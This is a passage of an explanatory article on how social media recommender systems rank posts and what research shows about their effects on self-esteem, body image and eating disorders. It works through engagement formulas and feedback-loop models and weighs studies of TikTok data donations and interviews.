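# How recommender systems affect self-esteem and mental health

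## How does a feed choose what to show, and which harms are at issue?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Social media companies use these systems to assemble the feed, the stream of posts or videos that people see when they open Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or X. Online shops and film services run similar software, but a social feed has no natural end and shows much more about other people, including their faces and bodies, what they eat, how they train and how they recovered from depression. Many parents, clinicians and legislators worry that the selection itself does harm. They fear, for example, that a teenager who lingers on a few dieting videos will be shown many more, come to dislike her body and eventually fall ill.

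### From a pool of posts to one screen

Instagram holds billions of posts, and its owner, Meta, cannot run its best model over all of them each time someone opens the app. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes how the app narrows them down for Explore, the section where people go to discover something new. The system gathers candidate posts with little computation, then applies slower and more accurate models to fewer and fewer of them.

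One way to gather candidate posts uses two neural networks. One turns Meta's data about a user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with data about each post. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's numbers are close to those of posts that draw engagement from that user. Engagement means measured responses such as watch time, likes, comments and shares. Posts whose numbers are close to the user's become candidates. Another method looks for posts similar to those the user has liked, saved or shared. In both methods, the user's past behaviour influences which posts are selected before ranking begins.

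A light model then thins out the thousands of candidates, and on Explore a heavier model examines roughly the best 100. The main Instagram feed works with larger numbers. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, a light model picks about 700 posts from accounts the user follows, and the system scores about 500 of them. For each post on Explore, the heavier model estimates how likely this user is to click on it, to like it, to ask for less of its kind, and so on. A weighted sum turns those estimates into one number:

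score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + w₃ × P(response 3) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of a response and w is the weight the company gives it. A higher predicted chance of an unwelcome response lowers the score. Meta, for example, subtracts a term for the chance that the user will choose "see less". X (formerly Twitter) gives the same formula in its May 2026 description of the For You feed, with fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, muting the author and reporting the post.

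A lot hangs on the weights. In the code that X made public in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records. Take two posts with invented probabilities, and ignore the formula's other terms:

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with the 2023 weights | Score if a reply counted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.195 | 0.07 |
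| Provocative claim about diet | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.435 | 0.06 |

The predictions are the same in the last two columns, but the order flips because the weights differ. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* distinguishes predicting how users would react from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. A feed's order therefore depends on the platform's weights as well as on what people want.

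Fixed rules also shape the result. Before scoring posts, X removes those the user has already seen, those with muted keywords and those from blocked accounts. After scoring, it lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and removes any that are spam or too violent. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to each other. It says this reduces repetitive themes, but its example is a shared soundtrack, and a series of dieting videos with different soundtracks could pass that sort of test. Companies also insert advertisements at this stage. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, leaked documents suggest that TikTok's staff could "heat" a video, boosting it by hand until it reached a target number of views.

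### What the companies disclose

Platforms are fairly open about what goes into the predictions. The inputs are either explicit signals, such as liking, following or pressing "Not Interested", or implicit signals, which platforms infer from behaviour such as lingering, replaying or skipping. YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes among its main signals, and its *Recommendations* page adds satisfaction surveys. TikTok (2023) counts finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), a review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, also lists more detailed signals, including pauses and swipe speed.

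These lists include predictions about time. Meta predicts how long a user will spend on a post, whether they will spend more than ten seconds on the first post in the feed, and whether it will keep them scrolling for the rest of the session. For suggested posts, Meta also predicts how long someone will stay in Reels, Instagram's short videos, after tapping on one, according to its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. LinkedIn also predicts "long dwell", according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

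None of these quantities directly measures enjoyment, let alone wellbeing. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls them proxies: companies cannot easily ask people after every post whether they were glad to see it, so they measure what they can and assume it tracks what people like. TikTok's design makes this easy because one video fills the screen until the user swipes it away, so each swipe records how long they watched.

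The companies say much less about the weights. Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X's 2026 description gives the form of the sum but not the values. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that partial code brings much clarity, because the role of X's own AI model in ranking remains obscure. Outsiders therefore know roughly how the ranking works, but they have to observe a particular person's feed to learn how it affects that feed.

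### Followed accounts and predicted interest

The original Instagram showed photos from accounts that the user had chosen to follow. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend only 7% of their Instagram time and 17% of their Facebook time on content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers. On TikTok, users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You feed, which never depended on friends.

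Meta calls posts from friended or followed accounts "connected" and everything else "unconnected". A recommender system can rank either kind, so a feed of followed accounts can also involve prediction. But the user chose those accounts and can edit the list, for example by unfollowing a fitness influencer they have tired of. A feed based on predicted interest has no such list. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that users then have less explicit control and less idea which action would change what they see.

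Users can switch the ranking off and see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can then fall by as much as 50%, that satisfaction also drops sharply, and that brands and publishers crowd the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri had an interest in defending ranking, because Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn it off. If his estimate is roughly right, ranking has a large effect on what people do, but that doesn't establish that it has a large effect on how they feel.

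### The harms

Self-esteem is a person's overall judgement of their own worth. Body dissatisfaction is narrower, a negative judgement of one's own body. These concerns differ by gender in France, where men worry more about muscularity and gaining weight, and women about being thin and toned, according to *Translation and Validation of a State-Measure of Body Image Satisfaction*. Internalisation means adopting a social ideal of thinness, muscularity or beauty as a personal standard. A person who knows that advertisers prize a lean body has internalised that ideal only once they start judging themselves against it.

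Unlike any of these, eating disorders are illnesses, in which disturbed eating, or behaviour aimed at controlling weight, damages health or daily life. The best known are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder. *The associations between autistic traits and disordered eating/drive for muscularity* describes an influential model that traces a wide range of eating disorders to a shared core problem, in which people judge themselves far too much by their eating, weight and shape. Body dissatisfaction is a risk factor for eating disorders, meaning that it raises the odds of developing one, but most people who dislike their bodies never do.

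Muscle dysmorphia is a preoccupation with being too small or insufficiently muscular, and it can affect people who look muscular to others. Compulsive exercise often accompanies it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classifies it as a form of body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in appearance, but *Idealized Body Images and Fitness Lifestyles on Social Media* reports continuing debate over whether it belongs closer to the eating disorders. It is more common in men, which is one reason research on thinness in young women cannot cover the whole subject.

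Clinical depression means low mood or loss of interest on most days for at least two weeks, along with symptoms such as poor sleep, exhaustion or a sense of worthlessness. Anxiety is an ordinary emotion that becomes a disorder when fear or worry is excessive, persistent and disabling. The diagnostic manual's criteria for generalised anxiety disorder include at least six months of such fear or worry.

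### A bad ten minutes and a lasting condition

Psychologists distinguish between a state, which is how someone feels now, and a trait, which is how they tend to feel. Body dissatisfaction can be either, and each needs a different questionnaire. The Body Image States Scale has six items on matters such as weight, attractiveness and how one looks compared with usual. Respondents answer for how they feel "right now at this very moment", as *#ForYou?* describes. *Body exposure and vocal analysis* used this scale alongside the Eating Disorder Inventory-2, in which respondents rate how often they have certain feelings about their body, from "never" to "always". For self-esteem, *Self-Compassion May Have Benefits for Body Image among Women* used a 20-item scale that measures short-term fluctuations, while the older Rosenberg scale measures a person's general level.

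Researchers need a momentary scale to respond within minutes, or it would be useless for an experiment in which people watch a few videos and then report how they feel. A dip on such a scale, even a reliable one, may therefore be gone within hours. Internalisation is supposed to be a lasting attitude, yet Griffiths and colleagues list a rise in it among the short-term effects that experiments have found. An answer that shifts within one session is weak evidence that a person has adopted a new standard.

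Standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety cover the previous two weeks and give a score that flags people who may be ill, but a clinician has to interview them to make a diagnosis. Some headlines about social media and mental illness ignore this distinction. *Prevalence and correlates of muscle dysmorphia*, a survey of boys and men in Canada and the United States, included no interviews and so refers only to "probable" muscle dysmorphia.

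### Four links

The claim that feeds damage mental health is a chain of smaller claims:

1. Ranking changes exposure: the user sees more posts of a certain kind than they otherwise would.
2. Exposure changes momentary feeling: the user feels worse during or just after viewing.
3. Repeated feeling changes a lasting condition: the bad moments add up to lower self-esteem, an eating disorder or depression.
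4. A different ranking would have prevented it.

The argument that a feed causes illness depends on the feed promoting certain content, the content making viewers feel bad, and those bad moments leading to illness. Each step can fail even if the others hold. A feed might fill up with fitness videos that don't affect most viewers, or the videos might make viewers feel bad for years, with the feeling fading each time. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that, for TikTok and eating disorders, the evidence supports meaningful short-term effects but longer-term trajectories remain unclear, so the step from bad moments to illness has the least support.

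People often don't ask what effect a different ranking would have had. Someone with an eating disorder may search for dieting videos and follow the people who make them, and a newest-first feed would then show them much the same material. Mosseri's feed full of brands might not be gentler either, since many brands sell clothes, cosmetics and supplements. Illness can also increase exposure, if people who already feel bad about their bodies linger on posts about bodies and the system responds by showing them more.

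### Reading the numbers

Studies use dozens of scales, and how much a fall of five points matters depends on how widely scores vary. Researchers therefore convert differences into standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If a questionnaire has an average of 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60, the SD is about 10 and a fall of five points is 0.5 SD. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that people with eating disorders compared their appearance with others' on TikTok more often than healthy people did, by 0.86 SD, which is conventionally considered a large difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an eating disorder made such comparisons more often than about 80% of the healthy group. At 0.1 SD the figure would be 54%, and with no difference between the groups it would be 50%.

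A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both always rise together). *Self-compassion, well-being, and body image concern in young Japanese women* reports that scores on a scale of momentary body dissatisfaction correlate at .49 with depression, −.66 with momentary self-esteem, and .59 with lasting body dissatisfaction. The .59 correlation means that momentary and lasting dissatisfaction are related but far from interchangeable.

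The .49 correlation doesn't show what causes what. It could arise because disliking one's body leads to depression, because depression makes people dislike their bodies, or because bullying causes both. Correlation also mixes up differences between people with changes within one person. Heavy users of an app may be unhappier than light users even if no individual grows unhappier in the weeks when they use it more. Only the change in one person over time, called the within-person effect, bears on whether more use makes that person feel worse.

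Researchers can account for rival causes by assigning people to groups at random. If they toss a coin for each of 200 people to decide who watches appearance videos and who watches nature videos, the people who were already depressed or bullied will fall about equally into both groups. A later difference in mood that is larger than chance would produce then comes from the videos. *Brief Mindfulness Meditation Protects Chinese Young Women's Body Image* randomly assigned which women received a short meditation, and participants rated their body dissatisfaction and mood on lines from 0 to 100 at three points. This kind of experiment can show only the effect of what was randomly assigned, and only for as long as the researchers kept measuring. To find out whether a different ranking would have prevented an eating disorder, researchers would have to randomly assign the ranking itself and follow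 people long enough for some of them to fall ill.

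## Why might a feed built to hold attention show people content that hurts them?

The usual explanation doesn't require anyone at a social media company to wish users ill. It has four steps:

1. People linger on what worries them, whether that is their weight, their skin or their state of mind.
2. The recommender system counts lingering as interest.
3. The system therefore shows them more of the same.
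4. What they would want on reflection never enters the score, so nothing corrects the mistake.

Each step in this engagement argument is an empirical claim, and some steps have much better evidence than others. The argument is plausible enough that people often repeat it as if it were a finding.

### Do people linger on what worries them?

Low mood seems to draw people towards gloomy material. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) asked 102 people to read two web pages, either very negative or neutral. The negative pages lowered people's mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the group that had read the negative pages chose pages with more negative text, by 0.44 SD. This moderate difference covers written text of every kind and doesn't measure how long people stayed on a page.

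Researchers can track where people look when they see pictures of bodies. In *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies*, Crisp, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed women two photographs of the same person side by side, one altered to look thinner and the other heavier. They expected women who disliked their own bodies to look longer at the thinner version, but found no such link among the 57 women they analysed after allowing for age and body mass index. Their earlier meta-analysis had found a link, but they suspect that unpublished null results had inflated it. They also excluded anyone who reported having had an eating disorder, so the result may not apply to the people at greatest risk. Evidence from men seems to give more support to the idea that hurtful images hold attention. According to the review *Attentional Biases Towards Body-Related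 Stimuli in Healthy Males*, men generally look longer at muscular images, and some studies find that this tendency is stronger in men who are unhappy with their muscles.

An engagement-based feed could hurt people who worry about their bodies even if they are no more drawn to images of bodies than anyone else. If nearly everyone looks at lean or muscular bodies slightly longer than at other things, the feed will show more of them to nearly everyone, and it will harm the people who find them upsetting.

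### Does the system mistake worry for interest?

Short-video platforms rely on watch time as their main signal of engagement, according to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026). But watch time is affected by a video's length, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that it does not always reflect interest. Some teenagers believe they have seen this problem in their own feeds. For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026), Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, who brought screenshots of their feeds. One 19-year-old described hesitating over a few videos that matched her low mood, "and then it just spirals". An 18-year-old complained that TikTok could not tell he was commenting on a video because he disliked it. The interviewees were volunteers who could not see how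 the software worked, so their accounts are good evidence of how a feed feels to use but weaker evidence of how it selects videos.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first 1,000 videos in viewing histories donated by 220 users. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if, for example, it shared a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end. After allowing for chance matches, they estimated that 30% to 50% of videos exploited a known interest. They treated the rest as exploration, in which the system shows a video to find out whether the user likes it. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. The difference in the average proportion of a video watched was smaller, at 93% compared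 with 84%.

Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation more than watch time does. Part of that result comes from their counting rule, which itself uses likes and follows, so people who like a lot of videos will tend to have more matches. If the conclusion still holds, lingering on a video without reacting matters less than the engagement argument implies, and a teenager who likes a physique video affects their feed more than one who stares at it unhappily.

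### Do considered wishes count for anything?

Platforms do give some weight to whether users like what they see. Meta subtracts points for a predicted "see less", as described above, and YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users to rate how well a video matched their interests, from 1 to 5. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%, and Meta now uses its predictions to modestly boost or demote videos. In a test with over 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose.

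The company surveys users, and their answers have some effect, but the survey question is about interest. A man preoccupied with being too small could truthfully give a 5 to every physique video that makes him feel worse. Few users ever see the survey, so the model estimates his answer using the main system's engagement predictions. This shortage of survey answers is a common obstacle. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, concludes that such signals have much untapped potential but are hard to use at scale.

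### Two selves and one signal

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries only to make its users happy. In the model, the platform can still make them less happy, because it judges their happiness by what they do. The paper starts from the example of a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest who emptied it loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

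The user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self. To the reflective self, a video is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough it would like to leave, but with probability p the last video appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective self gains nothing from these extra videos and loses the time. On average:

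session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. Here is what happens with invented values, v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Feed | Wanted videos | Extra videos | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
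| Videos that stay rewarding for longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish videos (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 videos to 14. A company that looks only at session length can't tell that one of them helped the user and the other took away most of the benefit. If p rises above five sixths, the reflective self expects to lose from a visit and stays away, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. In Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis, some gripping content is also more valuable to the reflective self, and then engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

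There is some evidence of this conflict. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, which found that people felt the most regret when they strayed from what they had opened the phone to do, including when recommendations drew them away. They strayed in about 60% of sessions.

However, an unwanted video in this model only wastes the user's time; it doesn't make them dislike their body. The reflective self also correctly forecasts the value of each visit and avoids the bad ones, so on average no user ends up worse off than if they had never opened the app. Explaining lower self-esteem requires the further assumptions that the videos hurt users and that users don't foresee the harm. Both are plausible, since a slow change in how someone sees their body would be hard to trace to a feed, but they need their own evidence.

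Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why impulsive behaviour might dominate the data. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour will favour them. Lerman calls this "functional misalignment", a mismatch between what the system optimises and the human goals it is supposed to serve, and neither more click data nor better predictions would fix it.

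Lerman applies this to bodies, arguing that people pay close attention to those with high status, so idealised bodies attract envy and engagement. The system then shows more of them. Viewers keep comparing their looks with those of people they think look better, which is called upward appearance comparison, and grow more dissatisfied with their bodies. Lerman presents no new data for this sequence. Lerman also uses the same mechanism to explain political polarisation, and an explanation this broad needs tests that could show it is wrong.

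### The loop in numbers

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the content doesn't change in response to what the user watched earlier. In Lerman's account it does, and a small calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose physique videos make up 5% of a feed and hold one user's attention 1.3 times as well as the rest, so that the user gives them 13 seconds where another video would get 10. Suppose too that after each round of viewing, the system multiplies their odds by 1.3. The odds compare physique videos with everything else, so they begin at 5 to 95. After n rounds:

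odds = (5 / 95) × 1.3ⁿ

share of the feed = odds / (1 + odds)

Ten rounds multiply the odds by 13.8, to 0.73, and the theme the user mildly preferred now makes up 42% of the feed, although nobody chose that outcome. If the share stays that high, the user is in a content bubble, a feed in which one theme takes a large and persistent share.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 1.3. With a ratio of 1.1, the share after ten rounds is only 12%. For a user who swipes away from physique videos a little early, with a ratio of 0.9, the share falls below 2%. These figures are illustrative. A real system scores individual videos using many signals, and outsiders don't know how long a "round" would last.

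In real feeds, exploration, diversity rules and boredom can all limit this loop. If exploration keeps 60% of the feed on the general mix, where physique videos make up 5%, and only the other 40% follows the loop, physique videos make up about 20% of the whole feed after ten rounds. That split is in the middle of the range that Vombatkere and colleagues estimated for TikTok. A diversity rule could instead cap physique videos at one in five, a limit the loop would reach in the sixth round. Boredom works more gradually. If the advantage of 1.3 shrinks as physique videos become more common and disappears once they fill a fifth of the feed, their share rises slowly towards 20% and stays there.

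| Round | Loop alone | With 60% exploration | With a limit of one in five | With boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 16% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 10 | 42% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 91% | 39% | 20% | 20% |

Exploration only slows the rise, and by round 20 the share is nearly eight times what it was at the start. The one-in-five limit and boredom both stop the rise at a fifth of the feed, which is still four times the starting share. Whether that harms this particular viewer depends on how they respond to a feed with one such video in five. Exploration is also how someone who never looked for such videos first sees one.

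Chance can also affect what a feed shows. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists, which were ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. The same songs became hits in some runs and flopped in others, and quality was a poor predictor of which songs succeeded. Similarly, two teenagers with identical worries could end up with quite different feeds because one happened to pause on a certain video in the first week.

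### What creators learn

Creators also keep changing the pool of videos a feed draws from, and they can see how many people each post reaches. A fitness coach whose shirtless clips reach ten times as many people as his advice on sleep has a reason to film more shirtless clips. Someone who posts about anxiety may find that "this cured me in a week" reaches more people than "this helped a bit".

Facebook's own research found that posts get more engagement on average the closer they come to the limit of what its rules allow, according to a November 2018 note by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg (reproduced in full in Dutch Ministry of Health correspondence, 2020). This held wherever Facebook drew the limit, and even when people said afterwards that they didn't like the posts. Photographs close to nudity, with revealing clothes or suggestive poses, followed the same pattern. Zuckerberg called this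 "a basic incentive problem" and said that Facebook had begun to reduce the distribution of such posts so that people would have less reason to make them.

Zuckerberg's admission about engagement is more credible because it went against the company's interests, although he also wanted to show that the company had a remedy. The remedy has a gap, since a penalty for near-nudity doesn't affect a fully clothed before-and-after video. It is less clear how strongly creators respond to engagement. Lerman cites research in which users posted more of whatever had earned engagement, but it was about anger and moral outrage. Fitness and beauty creators probably do something similar, since they have at least as much to gain from reaching more people.

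If creators respond to the ranking by showing leaner and more extreme physiques, the feed affects even people who never linger on physique videos. A user who switches to a newest-first feed still sees videos from this changed pool. An experiment that changed the ranking for some users and compared them with others would miss this effect, because both groups would see videos from the same creators.

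### Perhaps users want it

A feed might show people many physique videos simply because they want to see them. Kelly and Sharot found a mood spiral among people who chose their own web pages, and the link between mood and browsing remained when the researchers excluded participants who had visited password-protected social media pages. People can evidently maintain a spiral without a feed. They also make an effort to find distressing material. In *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, an interview study, participants whose usual site had disappeared looked for an equivalent elsewhere, and 12 of 14 said that different content met different needs depending on their mood.

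An engagement-based feed can do about as well as a newest-first feed on average and still serve people worse on a particular subject. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the two on Twitter by asking users which tweets they wanted. Users wanted 65% of the tweets in the engagement-based feed and 63% in the newest-first feed, and about 13% were unwanted in each. Among political tweets, however, 22% were unwanted in the engagement-based feed and 16% in the newest-first feed. These results aren't enough to tell whether posts about bodies resemble political tweets or the average in this respect.

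People's wishes for their feeds are also less definite than the engagement argument implies. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews in which a language model asked people what they wanted and raised cases they might not have considered. Of the users, 48% preferred these feeds to a baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline, and the rest were neutral. The gain was largest for people who had at first left out their more specific preferences. Many people seem to work out what they want from a feed only when asked about it.

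*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers a subtler version of the demand objection. Researchers running artificial accounts on YouTube had found that following recommendations led to increasingly extreme videos, but browsing logs showed that real people mostly reached extreme videos by other routes, such as links from other websites. The paper's simulation reproduces both findings. It has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, and the two most extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few users. The system recommends 20 items at a time, based on what similar users have consumed.

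Simulated users who picked at random drifted towards the extremes. Among those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. The outcome was different when users picked according to their preferences. To judge it, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a benchmark they call relative utility:

relative utility of a topic = value to the user of all items on the topic / value to the user of all items

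The benchmark is the share a topic would have if the user chose freely from the whole catalogue. If physique videos hold a fifth of the catalogue's value for someone but make up two fifths of what they watch, the system has amplified them. In the simulation, the share of extreme items consumed by users who followed their preferences never exceeded this benchmark, and on average was below it.

An artificial account that watches every dieting video to the end behaves more like the random pickers than like a real teenager, who gets bored, skips and searches for other things. Its feed may therefore exaggerate what the teenager would see. But the simulation is an imperfect guide to videos about bodies. An interest in good-looking people is common, unlike a taste for extreme politics, and TikTok shows viewers one video at a time rather than a menu of 20. Most importantly, a choice in the simulation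 always reflects value to the chooser. An impulsive viewer of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues describe would look like someone who gets great value from physique videos, and a system that exploited the impulse would appear to be meeting demand. The two explanations differ largely over whether people's choices reliably show what they value.

### What would tell the accounts apart

These explanations make different predictions about the same viewer. If people want physique videos, they should still say so the next day, and they should search for them if the feed stops supplying them. If people tire of such videos, the theme's share should rise and then fall back with no change to the system, though detecting this would take months of records. If the engagement argument is right, people should spend longest on videos they would later say they'd rather not have seen, and they shouldn't look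 for more when the feed stops offering them.

An experiment could check the last of these predictions fairly cheaply. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a study that kept the home feed, the interface and a pool of 1,000 popular short videos the same for everyone. The study varied only whether the videos recommended alongside the current one came from its own category or evenly from all five, and measured how many videos people watched. The same design would test most of the engagement argument if it included physique videos as a category, a scale of body dissatisfaction, and a question the next day about which videos people were glad to have seen. It would not test how creators respond, because that would show up only if a platform changed its ranking for a whole country or market.

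Platforms may already have data that partly answers this question. Meta's *ML Applications* mentions users who like a post and then ask to see less of its kind, which is about as close as behavioural data comes to showing a conflict between a user's impulses and their considered preferences. Meta could check whether this happens more often with posts about bodies than with posts about travel or cooking that hold attention equally well.

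## Do vulnerable users get more appearance, diet and fitness content?

If the engagement argument is right, people with eating disorders should receive more videos about bodies and food than other people do. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* using data donation, in which users give researchers the platform's record of what it showed them. The donors were 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy people. TikTok had delivered 1.03 million videos to them in one month.

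Griffiths and colleagues looked for four kinds of video: those about appearance, dieting or exercise, and "toxic" ones that promote eating disorders. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an essay by a psychotherapist, quotes their results:

| Type of video | Excess in the feeds of people with eating disorders | Times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
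| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Pro-eating-disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

The essay's figures don't establish its conclusion that algorithms target vulnerable young women. A system would produce the same pattern, without detecting illness in anyone, if it gave all users more of whatever held their attention or just responded to their searches.

Heavier use doesn't explain the difference. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues report that the two groups spent practically the same amount of time on TikTok, although the people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop.

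### How many videos is 4,343%?

A percentage excess says nothing about the number of videos unless one also knows how many the healthy group received. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, provide a way to estimate this. They analysed a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, who match the 2024 group in number and in the proportion with anorexia, and are probably the same people. On average, TikTok delivered 5,871 videos to each of them, of which 39 promoted eating disorders. If that is 44 times the healthy rate, a healthy person who watched as much would have received about one such video in the month:

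39 / 44 ≈ 0.9

This estimate is rough because the two analyses differ. The 2026 analysis matched hashtags more flexibly and set aside videos with both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags. The two also can't have covered exactly the same videos, since the 2024 total works out at about 11,300 per person, nearly twice as many as in the 2026 analysis. Still, the percentage is so large mainly because healthy people see almost no videos of this kind.

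The share of pro-eating-disorder videos also varied widely between patients. It averaged 1.2% of a patient's feed, but for half of the patients it was 0.3% or less, which is at most three videos in every thousand. For one patient it was 20.2%, or about one video in five. Without that patient, the average would be roughly 0.7%.

A smaller percentage increase can mean many more extra videos if that type of video is already common. Suppose, for illustration, that dieting videos make up 2% of a healthy person's feed. An excess of 335% would raise that to 8.7%, or 67 extra videos in every thousand. The 4,343% excess in pro-eating-disorder videos adds only about 12 in every thousand, even using the higher average of 1.2%. If ordinary dieting videos do any harm, they could do more in total than the extreme ones. But 39 pro-eating-disorder videos a month is more than one a day, and a clinician could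 reasonably think that too many for someone with anorexia.

It is less clear whether people with the most severe symptoms receive the most of this content. In the 2024 study, people whose feeds skewed more strongly towards the four types of video tended to have more severe symptoms. But among the 42 patients in the 2026 analysis, the share of pro-eating-disorder videos was almost unrelated to severity, with a correlation of .08. If the 2024 analysis pooled patients and healthy people, differences between the two groups could explain the whole link. With so few patients, the 2026 analysis had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .4 or more, so a modest link may well exist.

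### Do likes explain the difference?

People with eating disorders were much more likely than healthy people to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to "like" them. Griffiths and colleagues infer that TikTok's feed responds to implicit signals such as watch time. They warn clinicians that a patient who merely stops liking harmful videos probably won't change what TikTok recommends.

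The inference is reasonable, but it depends on ruling out likes, which are only one of the explicit signals. A patient who follows several dieting accounts without liking their videos would look the same in this comparison as someone whose feed had responded to watch time.

Likes could also matter more than the comparison suggests, because a slightly higher rate of liking could compound into a much larger difference in exposure. In the loop described earlier, an advantage of 10% per round multiplies the odds of seeing a theme by about four after 15 rounds, which is close to the excess for dieting videos. A larger role for likes would fit Vombatkere and colleagues' conclusion that likes and follows matter more than watch time. To settle this, researchers would need to record how long each person watched each video and what they did just before similar videos appeared.

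### Looking for recovery

Some people with eating disorders use TikTok for help with recovery. In the 2026 analysis, patients received an average of 139 videos with recovery hashtags in the month, more than three times the number that promoted eating disorders. But patients who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other. The correlation was .91, and it was still .81 after Griffiths and colleagues controlled for the total number of videos each person received.

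The videos themselves are part of the explanation. Griffiths and colleagues also examined 250 prominent posts with recovery hashtags, and half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or a romantic portrayal of illness. About a quarter of the relevant videos in the patients' feeds had hashtags of both kinds. A system that learns from hashtags, or from which users watch which videos, would have trouble distinguishing the two kinds of video.

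Interviews suggest that viewing recovery content can lead to recommendations of harmful content. For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the UK aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. Some described receiving a run of harmful videos after watching a single recovery video. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* summarises separate interviews with 31 UK adults. People who had looked for wellbeing and recovery posts described repetitive cycles of weight-loss and beauty content, but also said they had found support. Griffiths and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Pinterest, which recommended posts that reinforce eating disorders to a researcher who had viewed recovery posts.

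The correlation could still have a simpler explanation. A person who is ill may want to recover on some days and not on others, search accordingly, and end up with both kinds of video. Griffiths and colleagues didn't examine which kind appeared first.

### Meta's study of teenagers

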